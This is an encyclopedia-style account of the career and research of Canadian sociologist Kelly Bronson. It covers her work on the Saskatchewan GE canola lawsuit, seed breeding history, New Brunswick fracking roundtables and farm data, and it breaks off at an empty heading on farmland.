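# Kelly Bronson: career and research of a Canadian sociologist of technology

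## From plant genetics to the study of technology disputes, to about 2012

Kelly Bronson is a Canadian social scientist who studies disputes over new technologies, from genetically engineered crops and fracking to farm data and artificial intelligence (AI). She holds the Canada Research Chair in Science and Society, a federally funded post, at the University of Ottawa. Her work is relevant to debates about AI because she has spent more than two decades studying questions they also raise, namely who gets a say over a powerful technology and what happens to objections that have little to do with whether it works.

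Bronson's field is science and technology studies (STS), the branch of social science that examines how people make, use and govern science and technology, and whose values shape the results. Many STS scholars reject the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they know too little science and that education would therefore resolve their opposition. If that assumption is wrong, officials who answer objectors with more facts have misunderstood their objections. Responsible innovation instead holds that the people a technology affects should help shape it while its design can still change. In *Responsible to whom?* (2015), an article on the history of seed breeding, Bronson argues that once a tool is on the market, investment, law and habits of speech form around it, and the chance to build in other people's values is mostly gone.

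Genetically engineered (GE) seed and precision agriculture recur in Bronson's career. GE seed, also called genetically modified (GM) seed, has DNA that scientists have altered in the laboratory, for example so that the crop survives a weedkiller. Precision agriculture uses sensors, data and software to guide decisions such as how much fertilizer each part of a field gets. Bronson came to GE seed first, as a biologist. She turned to farm data only in 2015, as she told Lougheed (2022) in *From farm gate to server farm, harvesting a rich crop of data*.

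### From the laboratory to sociology

Bronson took an honours degree in environmental biology at Queen's University in Ontario. An older University of Ottawa staff profile, *Kelly Bronson*, mentions two biology degrees, without naming the second, and bench work in genetics and plant biology at Queen's. She then retrained, taking a master's degree at the University of Saskatchewan followed by a doctorate at York University in Toronto. Her current University of Ottawa profile lists the master's as "Sociology of Technology", while a biography from the Council of Canadian Academies, which convenes expert panels, lists it as "Sociology of Science".

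Bronson's doctorate is in communication and culture, and she brought an approach from science and technology studies (STS) to it, which was common enough. *Bridging Communication and Science and Technology Studies (STS)* (Millerand, Paré and Heaton, 2014) describes a steady exchange between the two fields. Communication researchers borrow STS concepts to study media technologies, and STS researchers borrow methods for analysing images, texts and rhetoric.

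A lawsuit drew Bronson out of the laboratory. She tells the story in *What We Talk about When We Talk about Biotechnology* (2009), an essay in a special issue of *Politics and Culture* on food sovereignty edited by Haiven and Stoneman (2009). She was working in a genetics laboratory at Queen's, and genetically engineered (GE) food was already controversial in Canada. In late 2001 the federal government's decision not to label food containing GE ingredients caused an outcry. The Consumers' Association of Canada supported the government even though, by Bronson's account, polls showed 95% of Canadians wanted labels. Government and industry replied that labels would be difficult to introduce and would lead people to make uninformed purchases. In the same year a review by the Royal Society of Canada, a leading scientific body, concluded that the technology carried potential risks to health and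 the environment.

Bronson found it hard to discuss any of this with other scientists. They usually answered that nobody had proved anything wrong with the science, so the public's dislike of it must be irrational. She did not yet have a name for this view, which is known as the deficit model.

### The canola case

On 10 January 2002, two organic farmers in Saskatchewan filed a claim against Monsanto Canada on behalf of the province's certified organic grain growers. Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company, sold Roundup Ready, a GE variety of the oilseed crop canola. The variety survives Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The growers alleged that GE pollen and seed had drifted so widely across the prairies that they could no longer sell canola as organic, and that Monsanto knew or ought to have known this would happen.

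The farmers were Larry Hoffman and Dale Beaudoin, and their suit also named Bayer CropScience, which sold a rival GE canola. The federal government had approved the open release of both crops. The farmers relied on negligence, nuisance, trespass and several environmental statutes, according to the case summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Larry Hoffman, et al. v. Monsanto Canada Inc., et al*. The summary describes the Saskatchewan Organic Directorate, through its Organic Agricultural Protection Fund, as the real force behind the action. The Western Producer, a prairie farm newspaper, put the planned class action at $14 million and 950 farmers.

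Bronson thought the organic growers would probably lose. Monsanto had already sued another prairie farmer, Percy Schmeiser, in 1998 for growing Roundup Ready canola without paying for it, and she thought the courts had little interest in deciding who is responsible for seed that spreads by accident. The growers must have known their chances were poor, which raises the question of why they went to court.

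She moved to Saskatchewan to find out. Her two-year ethnography, a study based on spending a long period among its subjects, included interviews with 20 people involved in the lawsuit or close to it. Most of the people she quotes are conventional or organic farmers, but she also spoke to food policy activists. The dispute became the subject of her master's thesis, and the 2009 essay draws on the same interviews.

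### What the farmers objected to

The farmers talked about ownership. They said a few companies were gaining control of seed, land and genetic resources, and farmers were losing the power to decide how to farm. None of the farmers attacked the science of genetic engineering as such, and none of the 20 discussed the lawsuit in purely tactical or technical terms. Wally Satzewich, an organic urban gardener, feared that farmers would end up as serfs to seed and chemical firms. Arnold Taylor, a cattle producer, complained that fertilizer prices rose with grain prices, so any gain went to the supplier. Others mourned the loss of local grain elevators and other shared institutions.

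Bronson drew on her farmer interviews again in *Responsible to whom?*, which includes some more personal details. Farmers who had switched to organic methods told her that their neighbours' disapproval of weedy fields was one of the hardest things to bear. Several said that the Saskatchewan Wheat Pool, a marketing cooperative, had lost touch with its members once it went private. Safety tests for new canola varieties don't cover such complaints about a way of life.

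Bronson asked the people involved why they had gone to court over grievances that seemed social, and they all replied that nobody would listen anywhere else. They had written to provincial and federal politicians, held public forums and staged protests. The National Farmers Union had called a boycott of Roundup. Darrin Qualman, a farm policy expert, said of officials that "they label us backwards or anti-science". The farmers had run into what STS scholars call scientized decision-making, in which a political choice is treated as a technical question and concerns not stated in scientific terms are left out.

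Qualman also gave Bronson an economic version of the complaint, which Bronson put in an endnote. Qualman argued that regulators and economists assess farm technologies one at a time, and each one improves the farmer's bottom line, but together these purchases had driven net farm income down to zero. This claim needs figures to support it, and Bronson offers none of her own. Still, it is a good example of an objection that someone could accept in full without disputing any safety study.

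She interprets the lawsuit as a kind of public performance, borrowing from Catriona Sandilands, an environmental thinker who draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt. Sandilands holds that environmental movements weaken themselves when they rest their case on scientific truth. Ordinary people cannot check a claim about the chemistry of food against their own experience, so the debate narrows to experts, whereas everyone can argue over opinions. Bronson thinks the farmers used the court to start such an argument. She grants that they were also defending a market for organic canola, but treats this as perhaps the lesser motive.

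Monsanto's side viewed the case in much the same way, but disapproved. At the appeal hearing in December 2006, company lawyers described the plaintiffs as anti-GM campaigners using the courts to advance a cause, according to The Western Producer's *Organic appeal heard* (2006). A Monsanto spokesperson, Trish Jordan, later called the case "more of a media issue for them than actually a legal issue". These comments are useful support for Bronson's interpretation because they come from people with no sympathy for the farmers.

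### The case against the deficit model, and its limits

Almost half of Bronson's interviewees had studied natural science, and she reports that all of them could talk comfortably about the state of testing on GE organisms. They still opposed the technology, which conflicts with the deficit model's prediction that opposition fades as scientific knowledge grows. Learning more about genetics would not resolve their objections. Evidence that a seed is safe to eat, for example, does not address an objection to one company owning the seed supply.

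Bronson cites larger British studies alongside her interviews. A 1995 survey found that people with considerable scientific knowledge were among the sharpest critics of particular uses of genetic science. Researchers at Lancaster University concluded in 2000 that the British public's hostility to GE food had to do with the industry's behaviour rather than a general dislike of science. These studies matter because 20 interviews can show that informed opposition exists and how people express it, but not how common it is or whether ignorance explains other people's views.

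People who join or support a lawsuit are also a poor guide to farmers in general. Many prairie farmers chose GE canola, and Bronson acknowledges in her essay that it was widely used. In *Canadian farmers fight the logic of market choice in GM wheat*, an interviewee from Agwest Bio, a Saskatchewan industry body, says that farmers do not have to pay for the seed, are not stupid, and buy it because they see a benefit. Bronson later responds that a farmer who tries GE canola may find it hard to go back, because the plants persist in the soil and the licence forbids saving seed. She offers this only as a partial explanation. Neither her interviews nor the sales figures distinguish farmers who were content from those who felt stuck. To do that, she would have needed to interview many growers who had no quarrel with Monsanto.

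The author's note in Haiven and Stoneman's issue describes Bronson as "a dedicated food sovereignty activist" with the Toronto Food Policy Council and a national food studies association. Food sovereignty is the idea that peoples have a right to decide how they produce and eat food, instead of leaving this to international markets. Bronson dates the term to the 1996 World Food Summit. She states in the essay's abstract that GE crops threaten food sovereignty, so she openly shared her interviewees' main concern. The quotations are still real, but a more sceptical interviewer might have pressed harder on the money, since the claim was for lost income. The claim also depended on a biological fact about how far canola spreads, so Bronson goes too far when she calls science irrelevant to the root of the farmers' dissent.

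By 2022, her view of the technology itself was less sweeping. She told Lougheed that year that GE crops could be "a good tool for a certain scale and type of farmer", but she still criticized the patents and infrastructure around them, and the inequity these create.

### How the lawsuit ended

The farmers' case never went to trial. On 11 May 2005 Justice Gene-Ann Smith of the Court of Queen's Bench refused to certify the class action, finding that the plaintiffs had not met the five criteria in Saskatchewan's Class Actions Act and that a class action was not the preferable procedure (*Judge says class dismissed*, The Western Producer, 2005). The provincial Court of Appeal upheld the decision on 2 May 2007, and on 13 December 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal. Organic Seed Alliance, an American group that supports organic seed growers, pointed out that this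 last refusal concerned the class action, not the merits of the complaint.

Hoffman and Beaudoin could still have sued as individuals, but they gave up that option in April 2008 because they were unwilling to face such large companies without the protection of class action law, according to The Western Producer's *Sask. organic farmers drop GM canola lawsuits* (2008). Jordan took the result as proof that Monsanto and Bayer had done nothing wrong, although the courts had not decided that. The two farmers believed their publicity had helped persuade Monsanto to shelve its GE wheat. Monsanto attributed the decision to the wheat industry's lack of support and said the lawsuit had nothing to do with it. A coalition of farm, consumer and health groups had been campaigning against the wheat since 2001, so any effect of the lawsuit would be hard to isolate.

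Bronson's essay came out in 2009, after these events, but it describes the case in the present tense, as an "ongoing conflict", and mentions none of the rulings. Readers who rely on it alone will think the suit was still active. The rulings would have helped her argument that the farmers wanted publicity, because a case that ended without a trial could have achieved little else.

### The doctorate at York

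By then Bronson was in the fourth year of her doctorate at York and had moved to another subject. She was studying the history of Canadian government science on *E. coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that causes severe food poisoning, and how official documents describe food risks. In Saskatchewan she had listened to people who felt that officials would hear only technical arguments. In the new project she turned to the government scientists and regulators who decide what counts as a food risk.

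She also co-edited the 2007 textbook *Interdisciplinary Perspectives in Food Studies* with Mustafa Koc and Rod MacRae. Her university profiles and Council of Canadian Academies biography confirm that she completed the doctorate, but they omit the dissertation's title, its supervisor and the year of the degree. No other public record of these details has been found.

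## St. Thomas University: seeds, fracking and the first work on farm data, about 2013 to 2017

Bronson joined St. Thomas University, a small liberal arts university in Fredericton, New Brunswick, as an assistant professor in 2013, according to *Faculty*, the staff list in the university's 2015–16 calendar. Her Council of Canadian Academies biography lists three years as director of the STS programme there. However, the student newspaper, The Aquinian, called her acting director in *STU research helps take the mask off energy institute* (October 2014), and the university still used that title in its 2016–17 calendar.

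St. Thomas University's 2014–15 calendar omits Bronson and lists Jane Jenkins as director, so Bronson probably took over as director during 2014. The 2017–18 calendar lists Bronson only as an assistant professor, with Jenkins as acting director. An undated author's note describes Bronson as a candidate for a Canada Research Chair at the University of Ottawa. None of these records gives the date she left St. Thomas, but 2017 is the most likely year.

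### How farmers lost control of seed

Farmers in Saskatchewan had told Bronson that a few companies were gaining control of their seed. In *Responsible to whom?* she tries to explain how that happened and why so few people objected at the time. She relies heavily on two earlier histories, one by Brewster Kneen, who interviewed Canadian plant breeders, and one by Devlin Kuyek.

In the early twentieth century the federal government paid for plant breeding at universities across Canada. Private companies had little interest, because Canada's farmers were few and worked in very different climates. Many of the public breeders had grown up on prairie farms and still visited working ones. Under the Seeds Act of 1923, as Bronson describes it, the government licensed a new variety only if it beat the best one already on sale, and farmers on the Registration Recommending Committees helped judge whether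 it did. Some farmers then multiplied the new seed for sale to others, and buyers could save part of each harvest to plant the next year. Even in the late 1970s, two thirds of Canadian agriculture still depended on uncertified or farmer-derived seed.

Over the following decades the breeders came to believe in productivism, the idea that more output is good for everyone. In this view, a farm is a business that should produce the largest crop with the least labour or time, and the country gains by exporting the surplus. A federal task force adopted the idea in 1969. It foresaw "a substantial reduction in the number of farms" and wanted the remaining ones to be profit-oriented businesses. Bronson objects that higher output can hurt the people who produce it. When every farm grows more, prices fall, and smaller farmers who cannot afford the next improvement lose their land to larger ones. Rural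 schools and churches then lose the families who supported them.

Hybrid seed suited productivist goals because the plants yield more, an effect called hybrid vigour. Breeders make hybrid seed by fertilizing plants with their own pollen for several generations, until each line is uniform, and then crossing the lines. But seed saved from a hybrid crop grows into very uneven plants, so farmers who want the same results must buy new seed every year. Publicly funded breeders also created a market for chemical companies, because hybrids need fertilizer and pesticides, as well as irrigation, to reach their high yields, and a field of genetically uniform plants is more vulnerable to pests.

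With GE seed, those companies took over the seed as well. By the late 1990s some were reporting weaker sales, and new pesticides were expensive to develop. Bronson cites an estimate that developing one could cost up to 100 times as much as bringing a new plant variety to market. The companies bought seed firms in deals worth more than US$18 billion between 1997 and 1999, and sold crops that could survive their own weedkillers. By 1999 such crops made up 78% of all GE planting worldwide. Farmers who save hybrid seed get a poor crop from it, but the licence for GE seed forbids them to save it at all.

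Bronson attributes the lack of protest to culture. Governments and advertisers described each new kind of seed as an improvement and the farmer as an entrepreneur who would naturally want it. Her best example is a 1972 series in *National Geographic*, which showed a "farmer-executive" pointing across a long desk. People who already thought of farming this way had little reason to see new seed as political.

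Her account of how power shifted is persuasive, but she overstates how far anyone planned it. She writes that hybrid seeds "were designed to grow the power of agricultural corporations", yet she also reports that the early breeders did not intend this. Henry Wallace, an American pioneer of hybrid maize, hoped hybrids would give farmers the control over output that corporations already had. Bronson borrows the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea that a technology's design can favour some people over others, but this can happen unintentionally. Canola, one of her main examples, also fits the sequence only loosely, since its first varieties in the 1970s were not hybrids.

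It is also unclear whether Bronson's remedy would have worked. She suggests that involving more kinds of people, formally and early, might have produced seeds that suited more farmers. But farmers already sat on the registration committees, and Kneen allowed that a more democratic process might have reached the same decisions. Including farmers does not help much if the committee members already accept that a better seed is one that yields more. Bronson found a similar problem when she studied a public forum on fracking in New Brunswick.

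### The fracking roundtables

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, drillers force chemically treated water into deep shale until the rock cracks and releases gas or oil. By 2013 fracking had divided New Brunswick. On 17 October that year, a conflict between members of the Elsipogtog First Nation, a Mi'kmaq people, and the American shale gas exploration company SWN turned into a violent standoff. A few months earlier, the Conservative provincial government had set up the New Brunswick Energy Institute to provide independent evidence and a forum for debate. Scientists sat on its Scientific Advisory Council, and a separate roundtable brought together people from the gas industry, First Nations, farming, medicine, environmental groups and other interests.

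The institute invited Bronson to take part in the roundtable. She declined because she had just moved to the province and did not know the debate or local needs, but she thought it would make a good research subject. The institute let her observe two meetings, in October 2013 and March 2014, and gave her recordings of all three held up to then, including the first, in August 2013. (The Aquinian reported that she had observed all three.) She and a research assistant transcribed the recordings, producing 161 pages. She published the results in *(Re)Producing Power* (2016).

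Bronson coded the transcripts inductively, drawing her categories from the text instead of fixing them beforehand. She asked how the organizers framed the discussion and whose views its structure and language helped or hindered. She also looked at how far technical matters crowded out social, political and cultural ones, and at what the speakers took for granted.

The organizers expected science to restore trust. Louis LaPierre, the institute's first chair, told members that many New Brunswickers did not believe their government would do what it promised. His solution was an independent body that would examine peer-reviewed evidence. He called the advisory council "the brains" of the institute and asked roundtable members to share its findings with their "constituents".

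Members had little say in what the council studied. Meetings were mainly presentations by executives and outside experts, with a short period for questions. At the third meeting, one member still had no sense of "what we're being asked to do as a roundtable". Another asked how the institute chose projects such as a two-year study of well water. David Besner, who had replaced LaPierre, answered that the advisory council chose them. The well water study had begun as an unsolicited proposal from one of the council's members.

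### What the discussion left out

Speakers at the roundtable treated risk as something scientists measure and regulators then manage. Bronson found that nobody questioned this definition, and that it kept several local concerns out of the discussion. Indigenous activists had spoken of water as a life force, but the speakers discussed it as a scarce resource with industrial and recreational uses. They also did not discuss environmental activists' fear that fracking would strengthen monopoly companies.

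This is the same scientized decision-making that the Saskatchewan farmers had faced. It can happen without anyone banning a topic, although one member of the advisory council came close in March 2014, when he urged the roundtable to discuss "the real issues" and avoid "phony" ones invented by people who were "ideologically driven".

In Bronson's health example, the province's chief medical officer of health had warned in 2012 about boom-and-bust industries, which bring large temporary workforces into rural areas. The risks included sexually transmitted infections, domestic violence and stress-related illness. The roundtable did not discuss these, although researchers can measure all of them. The institute therefore had a narrow idea of science, centred on geology, engineering and water. A broader panel of scientists would have addressed some of the missing concerns, but not who should profit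 from the gas or what water means to a community.

Alternatives to fossil fuels also got little attention. In October 2013 a member suggested that the province might be relying too much on gas. Besner turned the conversation to the limits of energy storage, and the discussion ended. At the same meeting two employees of NB Power, the provincial electricity company, presented plans for renewable energy and a smarter grid. Besner skipped the questions so that the group could get to lunch sooner. In March a representative of TransCanada, a pipeline company, told members that a proposed oil pipeline would add $2.8 billion to New Brunswick's economy.

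In Bronson's view, technical discussion can hide choices about values. Someone who studies how much water an industry can safely use has already decided to treat water as a resource. The decision may be reasonable, but the data cannot justify it, and people who see only the data may not notice that someone made a choice.

### The institute's defence and the study's limits

Bronson wrote that the institute provided "much-needed" scientific information on fracking and made genuine efforts to be independent. It was legally separate from government, and it took out liability insurance so that members could speak freely. Tom Al, an earth scientist on the advisory council, told The Aquinian that the previous government had committed $1 million a year but "never really stepped in to tell us what to work with". He said the council concentrated on fracking because that was on everyone's mind, and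 that it was starting work on renewables.

Al's account is compatible with Bronson's findings. Bronson told the newspaper that the people involved shared values, which would explain why an independent institute and a pro-fracking government often sounded alike. If she is right, stricter rules against political interference would have changed little. The institute would have needed different people or a different way of choosing its questions.

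The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Bronson gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how much of the 161 pages concerned technical matters. She did not interview the members, and she accepts that she cannot tell from her data why they left so much unchallenged. Some of her interpretations are debatable. As evidence that no real deliberation took place, she notes that nobody raised their voice, but people can deliberate quietly. After the pipeline presentation, a member asked whether the promised tax revenue was a real gain or just money moving in a circle. Bronson takes this as a sign that members had accepted the company's economic framing, but the member was also challenging the company's figures.

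The recordings also caused problems because speakers usually did not identify themselves. Bronson attributes one remark from October 2013 to LaPierre as director but names Besner as director at the same meeting. Her bibliography includes a November 2013 CBC report that a First Nations member had resigned from the institute, but she does not discuss it. If that person sat on the roundtable, the resignation may partly explain why Indigenous views of water were missing the following March.

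She also puts LaPierre's downfall in an endnote, as a side story. He lost the chair after it emerged that he had lied about his scientific credentials for forty years. This seems to deserve more attention, because he had asked the public to trust the institute on the strength of its science. People who doubted the institute now had a good reason that had nothing to do with misunderstanding fracking.

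The Liberals won the provincial election in autumn 2014, after a campaign that split voters over fracking, and imposed a moratorium on it that December. A commission appointed by the new government reported in February 2016 that earlier consultations, including the roundtables, had relied on technical panels. The commission valued the panels' science but concluded that "it alone cannot guide the development of effective public policy". Bronson cites this in support of her own findings. By early 2015 she was also developing a public engagement "lab", which was to start by bringing citizens, engineers and planners together to discuss alternative energy.

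### The turn to farm data

Bronson returned to the study of farming with her next project, "Making Data Matter", which examined big data in the agri-food sector. Big data are data sets so large that people need software to find patterns in them. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), Canada's federal funder of research in those fields, awarded her $64,556 for the project. SSHRC's *Insight Development Grants*, the list of awards from the February 2016 competition, names four other researchers on the project: Irena Knezevic, Tracey Lauriault and Merlyna Lim of Carleton University in Ottawa, and Paul Peters of the University of New Brunswick.

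Knezevic became Bronson's main collaborator on the subject. In 2016 the two published *Big Data in food and agriculture*, a short commentary in the journal *Big Data & Society*. They had reviewed the digital tools on the market and thought some could shift power between farmers and large corporations. They asked who owned the information that farmers sent to Monsanto through Weed ID, a free phone app, and whether the data collected by John Deere's farm machinery raised privacy problems. They left both questions unanswered and called on big data researchers to investigate them.

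A farmer who could not identify a weed could use the app to send information about it to Monsanto, whose scientists would help. Bronson told The Aquinian that the company might be offering this out of benevolence, but "my suspicion is this is field research for Monsanto". That would mean farmers were doing unpaid work for the company's researchers. She had no evidence of this yet. She planned to begin interviews in early 2017 with people who designed such tools and farmers who used them, to learn what each side gained and what farmers gave up by using the tools.

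Bronson and Knezevic also wrote an article for food scholars in 2016, which Carleton University's *Big data and AI in food and agriculture* lists among their joint work. Its title warns that these scholars "can no longer ignore the rise of big data". Bronson and Knezevic were concerned that the new tools might favour productivist farming over other kinds, as Bronson believed hybrid and GE seed had done. The comparison with seed gave them something to test, but an important difference is that a company can copy a farmer's data and leave the farmer with the original. Any harm would therefore depend on what the company did with its copy.

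In September 2017 Bronson and Knezevic wrote in Policy Options, a Canadian public affairs magazine, that they had spent a year trying to find out who was making the decisions about digital farming in Canada and who benefited. Their early interviews with people in industry and government and on farms suggested that the role of digital technology was "complex". They had yet to work out what would count as success in data-driven farming, or how to measure it.

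## University of Ottawa: the research chair and the book on farm data, to 2024

Bronson continued this research at the University of Ottawa, where she became an assistant professor in the School of Sociological and Anthropological Studies, most likely in 2017. She later received the Canada Research Chair in Science and Society, a five-year Tier 2 chair for emerging researchers. Her first term probably began in 2018 or 2019, since the chair came up for renewal in the programme's second cycle of 2023, according to the university's *15 Canada Research Chairs to boost innovation at uOttawa*. Her tenure and promotion to associate professor took effect on 1 May 2022, according to the university's *Dr Kelly Bronson receives tenure*.

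A Tier 2 chair is worth $120,000 a year, or $600,000 over a full term. Most of the money supports the chair and the chairholder's research, according to the University of Guelph's *Federal Support for U of G Researchers, Including Canada Research Chairs*. According to the University of Ottawa's summary of the plans for her second term, Bronson will examine data policies, study how new technologies affect marginalized communities, and create "responsible AI frameworks" for policymakers and farmers. The summary does not specify what the frameworks would contain or whether anyone would have to follow them.

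### The immaculate conception of data

Bronson's main work from her first term is *The Immaculate Conception of Data* (2022), published by McGill-Queen's University Press. She opens it with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. The scandal made many people wary of Facebook and Google, but Bronson noticed that hardly anyone had become wary of John Deere or Monsanto, which were collecting data in much the same way.

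Sensors on a new tractor record the state of the soil and crop. The tractor sends these records to the manufacturer, whose data scientists combine them with records from other farms and look for patterns. The company then sells farmers advice, based partly on their own data, on what to plant and when. Sullivan (2023), in *The immaculate conception of data*, a review of the book, adds that companies also sell farm data to other firms. Monsanto's interest in farm data was clear by 2013. Bronson told Lougheed that it paid almost $1 billion that year for Climate Corporation, which used AI to predict the weather. A representative of one precision agriculture company told Bronson that Google had replaced Monsanto as its biggest competitor.

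For the book she studied company scientists, farmers who use the new tools, and activist programmers who build open-source alternatives that anyone may use and change. The activists belonged to groups such as farmOS, Farm Hack and the Gathering for Open Agricultural Technology (GOAT). Sullivan calls the fieldwork extensive but does not say how many people Bronson interviewed. Most of the Canadian farmers ran large operations with a lot of expensive machinery.

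The companies kept their data private and sold advice based on it, while the activists wanted farmers to control the data and share it. But people on both sides told Bronson that data was "raw" or "untouched by the human", as if sensors simply collected facts already present in the field. Both sides also expected great things from data. Bronson calls this combination of beliefs the immaculate conception of data.

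Bronson thinks the first belief is wrong because people shape farm data at every stage. They decide which crops to measure and what the software should improve. Scientists have to check the software's estimates of soil conditions against real soil, and farmers have to enter information about their crops before an algorithm can learn from it. If everyone treats the data as raw, these decisions are easy to miss, and advice that reflects a company's priorities looks like a fact about the field. She had made a similar point about the fracking roundtables in New Brunswick.

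Bronson thinks her interviewees used the idea of pure data because it helped them, not because they were fooled by it. It let companies promise greener farms and activists promise fairer ones without having to defend the choices behind their data.

### Why the advice suits large grain farms

The effects of these decisions are easiest to trace in the choice of crops. Bronson writes in *Four reasons we should think twice about a data-driven approach*, a short essay based on the book, that most farm data concern a few crops such as corn, canola and soy. A company that wants to tell canola growers how much fertilizer to use can collect records from thousands of canola fields, compare yields under different treatments, and sell the advice to every other canola grower. These farms already buy machinery and chemicals, and can afford advice as well.

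A farm that grows thirty kinds of vegetables in short rows gets little from this. The company has few records of its crops and little reason to collect more, because each crop would bring in only a few customers with small budgets. Tools that recognize crop diseases from images have a similar problem. Developers have mostly trained them on fields of a single crop, so they do poorly where different plants grow together, as Gugganig and Bronson, in *Perspective*, explain. (Mascha Gugganig is an anthropologist who worked with Bronson at Ottawa.)

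The machinery also pays off mainly on large farms. Dan, a Prairie farmer, told the researchers that GPS steering was worthwhile for him because it stopped him from driving over the same strip twice. He said that an overlap of two feet on every pass soon adds up. With a sprayer 100 feet wide, for example, it would mean treating about 2% of the land twice. On a 5,000-acre farm, that would waste enough chemicals and fuel for 100 acres. On a five-acre vegetable farm, it would waste only enough for a tenth of an acre, and saving that much would never pay for the equipment.

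The example shows a real bias, but it is less clear how much harm the bias does. Bronson also argues that there is little hard evidence, such as multi-year field trials, that digital tools work better than established methods like cover cropping and longer crop rotations. If so, a vegetable grower without digital tools may not be missing much. The stronger complaint is that public funds have supported these tools although they serve mainly large farms, as the University of Ottawa pointed out in announcing one of her grants. Small farms could lose out from this spending even if the tools turned out to be useless.

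Bronson also worries that a company that knew where pests were spreading could charge more for pesticide in the places that needed it most. She notes that seed and chemical suppliers have long charged more in regions that depend on them, so the worry is reasonable. But she gives no case of a company using farm data this way, and she admits that outsiders can only guess, because trade secrecy law protects the data and the algorithms. In 2022 she told Lougheed that Canada had no regulations for agricultural data.

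Bronson does not completely dismiss the hope that data will make farming greener. Tobias Menne, who led Bayer's digital farming unit, predicted that the company would charge for results instead of products, and so would do better the fewer products it sold. If Bayer earned its money that way, it would have a reason to help farmers use less pesticide. But Bronson doubts whether more data is the best route to sustainable farming. She would rather see a greater variety of farms and crops, with more people involved in the decisions.

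### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers generally admired the book. Sullivan found it "deeply thoughtful, sharply argued, and empirically rich". *A Discussion of The Immaculate Conception of Data by Kelly Bronson* (Legun, Blancaneaux and colleagues, 2023) presents edited comments by sixteen scholars from two book club meetings, without naming who made each one. Several thought the overlap between companies and activists was an important discovery. The discussion also included the most serious objections to the book.

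One point was that the activists in the book are unusual. Plenty of people who want to change the food system are suspicious of data, and a participant thought the enthusiasts were a fairly small group. Sullivan made the related point that Indigenous people and farm workers might well reject data-driven farming altogether. Bronson does discuss farm workers, who she fears will become "machine minders", and she notes that crops such as tomatoes and leafy greens often still need human labour. But her two main chapters are about companies and farmers on one side and activists on the other.

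This objection seems right, and it narrows the finding. Bronson chose activists who build data tools, so it is no surprise that they value data. It is more interesting that people who object to corporate control of data can still think of the data themselves as neutral. Their tools might still lead to different results. Another participant in the discussion by Legun and colleagues observed that the two sides value different kinds of data. A platform that tracked soil health would encourage different decisions from one that tracked only yield, whether or not its programmers called their data raw.

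Some participants doubted that the companies' data were worth much. One said that too few farmers contribute, so companies are hoarding records that cannot do what the companies promise. Another pointed out that a seed or a pesticide acts on the crop, while data can only guide the farmer's decisions. Bronson fears that data will entrench the power of large agribusinesses, which is less likely if the data are no good. Even then, farmers could lose money by following the advice, and the companies could use it to attract investors.

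Nearly all the reviewers wanted more about the rest of the world. Strömberg (2023), in *"Flawless" data*, asked for more Indigenous voices and more smallholders from the Global South. In the discussion by Legun and colleagues, a participant who had worked on Māori approaches to data described a model of guardianship, in which people have duties towards data that come from their land. Another participant said the companies' claim that farmers lack information resembled what colonial officials had said. The claim also resembles the deficit model, except that farmers are now said to lack data instead of science. The book does not answer the criticism of its geographic coverage, though other research has the same gap. Big Data & Society (2026) still described much of the research on digital farming as focused on North America.

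Strömberg also wanted to read about the fuel, minerals and cheap labour behind farm data. Bronson's book mentions greenhouse gas emissions and environmental injustice. She and Gugganig go further in their chapter, covering electricity use, mining for microchips and violence around cobalt mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They report that if the cloud were a country, it would have the fifth-largest electricity demand in the world. However, the figure comes from a 2012 Greenpeace report and covers all cloud computing, so it doesn't show how much energy farm data use. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether savings in fertilizer and fuel would outweigh the extra electricity.

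### Diversity by design

Bronson had already begun "Diversity by design", a project on the farmers who were mostly missing from her book. She led it with Gugganig, and her partners included Irena Knezevic, her earlier collaborator on farm data, and Jason Millar, who holds a Canada Research Chair in the ethical engineering of AI and robotics at Ottawa. The project began in 2021 and was due to last three years. It received an Insight Grant from SSHRC, whose jury ranked it third, and further money from the university's Alex Trebek Forum for Dialogue.

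The team wanted to know what small and mixed farms needed from digital tools, if anything, and to take the answers to federal policymakers. Millar designed workshops in which farmers would meet technology developers, officials and researchers. The workshops, an application of responsible innovation, were meant to expose ethical problems in existing tools and then imagine better designs. The team also held talks with Microsoft Canada about bringing ideas from the project to market, according to the University of Ottawa.

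The main published results come from a survey and 12 farm visits in Eastern Ontario and western Quebec. Bronson and Patricia Larkin, a scientist at an Ottawa centre for health risk assessment, report in *The use of digital agriculture by Ontario's small farmers* that about 115 producers took part in the survey. Their slides, *The uses of digital agriculture by producers*, give the number as 109. Almost half of the farmers defined digital agriculture in positive terms, and about 12% in negative ones.

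The farmers most often named marketing as the main advantage of digital tools. Many small producers already relied on older technology to find customers and keep in touch with them, and one liked selling online "so I can focus on growing". A vegetable grower may gain more from a good online shop than from a sensor, although governments and companies tend to think of digital farming as something that happens in the field.

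Among small farms, 18% mentioned price as a barrier, compared with 9% of large ones. The difference fits Bronson's argument, but in a survey this small it could reflect only a few people's answers. The researchers also counted any farm over 100 acres as large, and a 100-acre farm is small by Prairie standards, so the survey does not compare vegetable growers with the big grain farms that the main platforms serve.

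During the farm visits, small producers showed little interest in robots and automation. Their work is less repetitive than work on a single-crop farm, and many saw farming as a way of life more than a business. Some survey respondents were exceptions, including one who was delighted with an automated system that waters a greenhouse and controls its temperature. Small growers may object mainly to automation designed for other kinds of farms.

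Of Bronson and Larkin's findings, the one on privacy fits least well with Bronson's earlier work. She and Knezevic had raised privacy as a possible problem in their 2016 commentary, but it did not seem to concern these farmers, and some would happily share their data widely. They were especially willing to share with farmers like themselves, but Bronson told the University of Ottawa that small farmers mistrusted digital tools because they associated them with corporate power. The activists' idea of shared data might therefore appeal to these farmers if the tools were cheap.

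The sample was young, with about 62% of respondents under 45. The survey was also online, so it probably missed farmers who avoid computers. Bronson and Larkin do not report the results of Millar's workshops. Almost every Ontario farmer they spoke to complained that the province did little for small and biodiverse farms, while farmers in Quebec said they had chosen that province because its government supported them. If these accounts are typical, better software would solve only part of the problem.

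### Farmland as a financial asset

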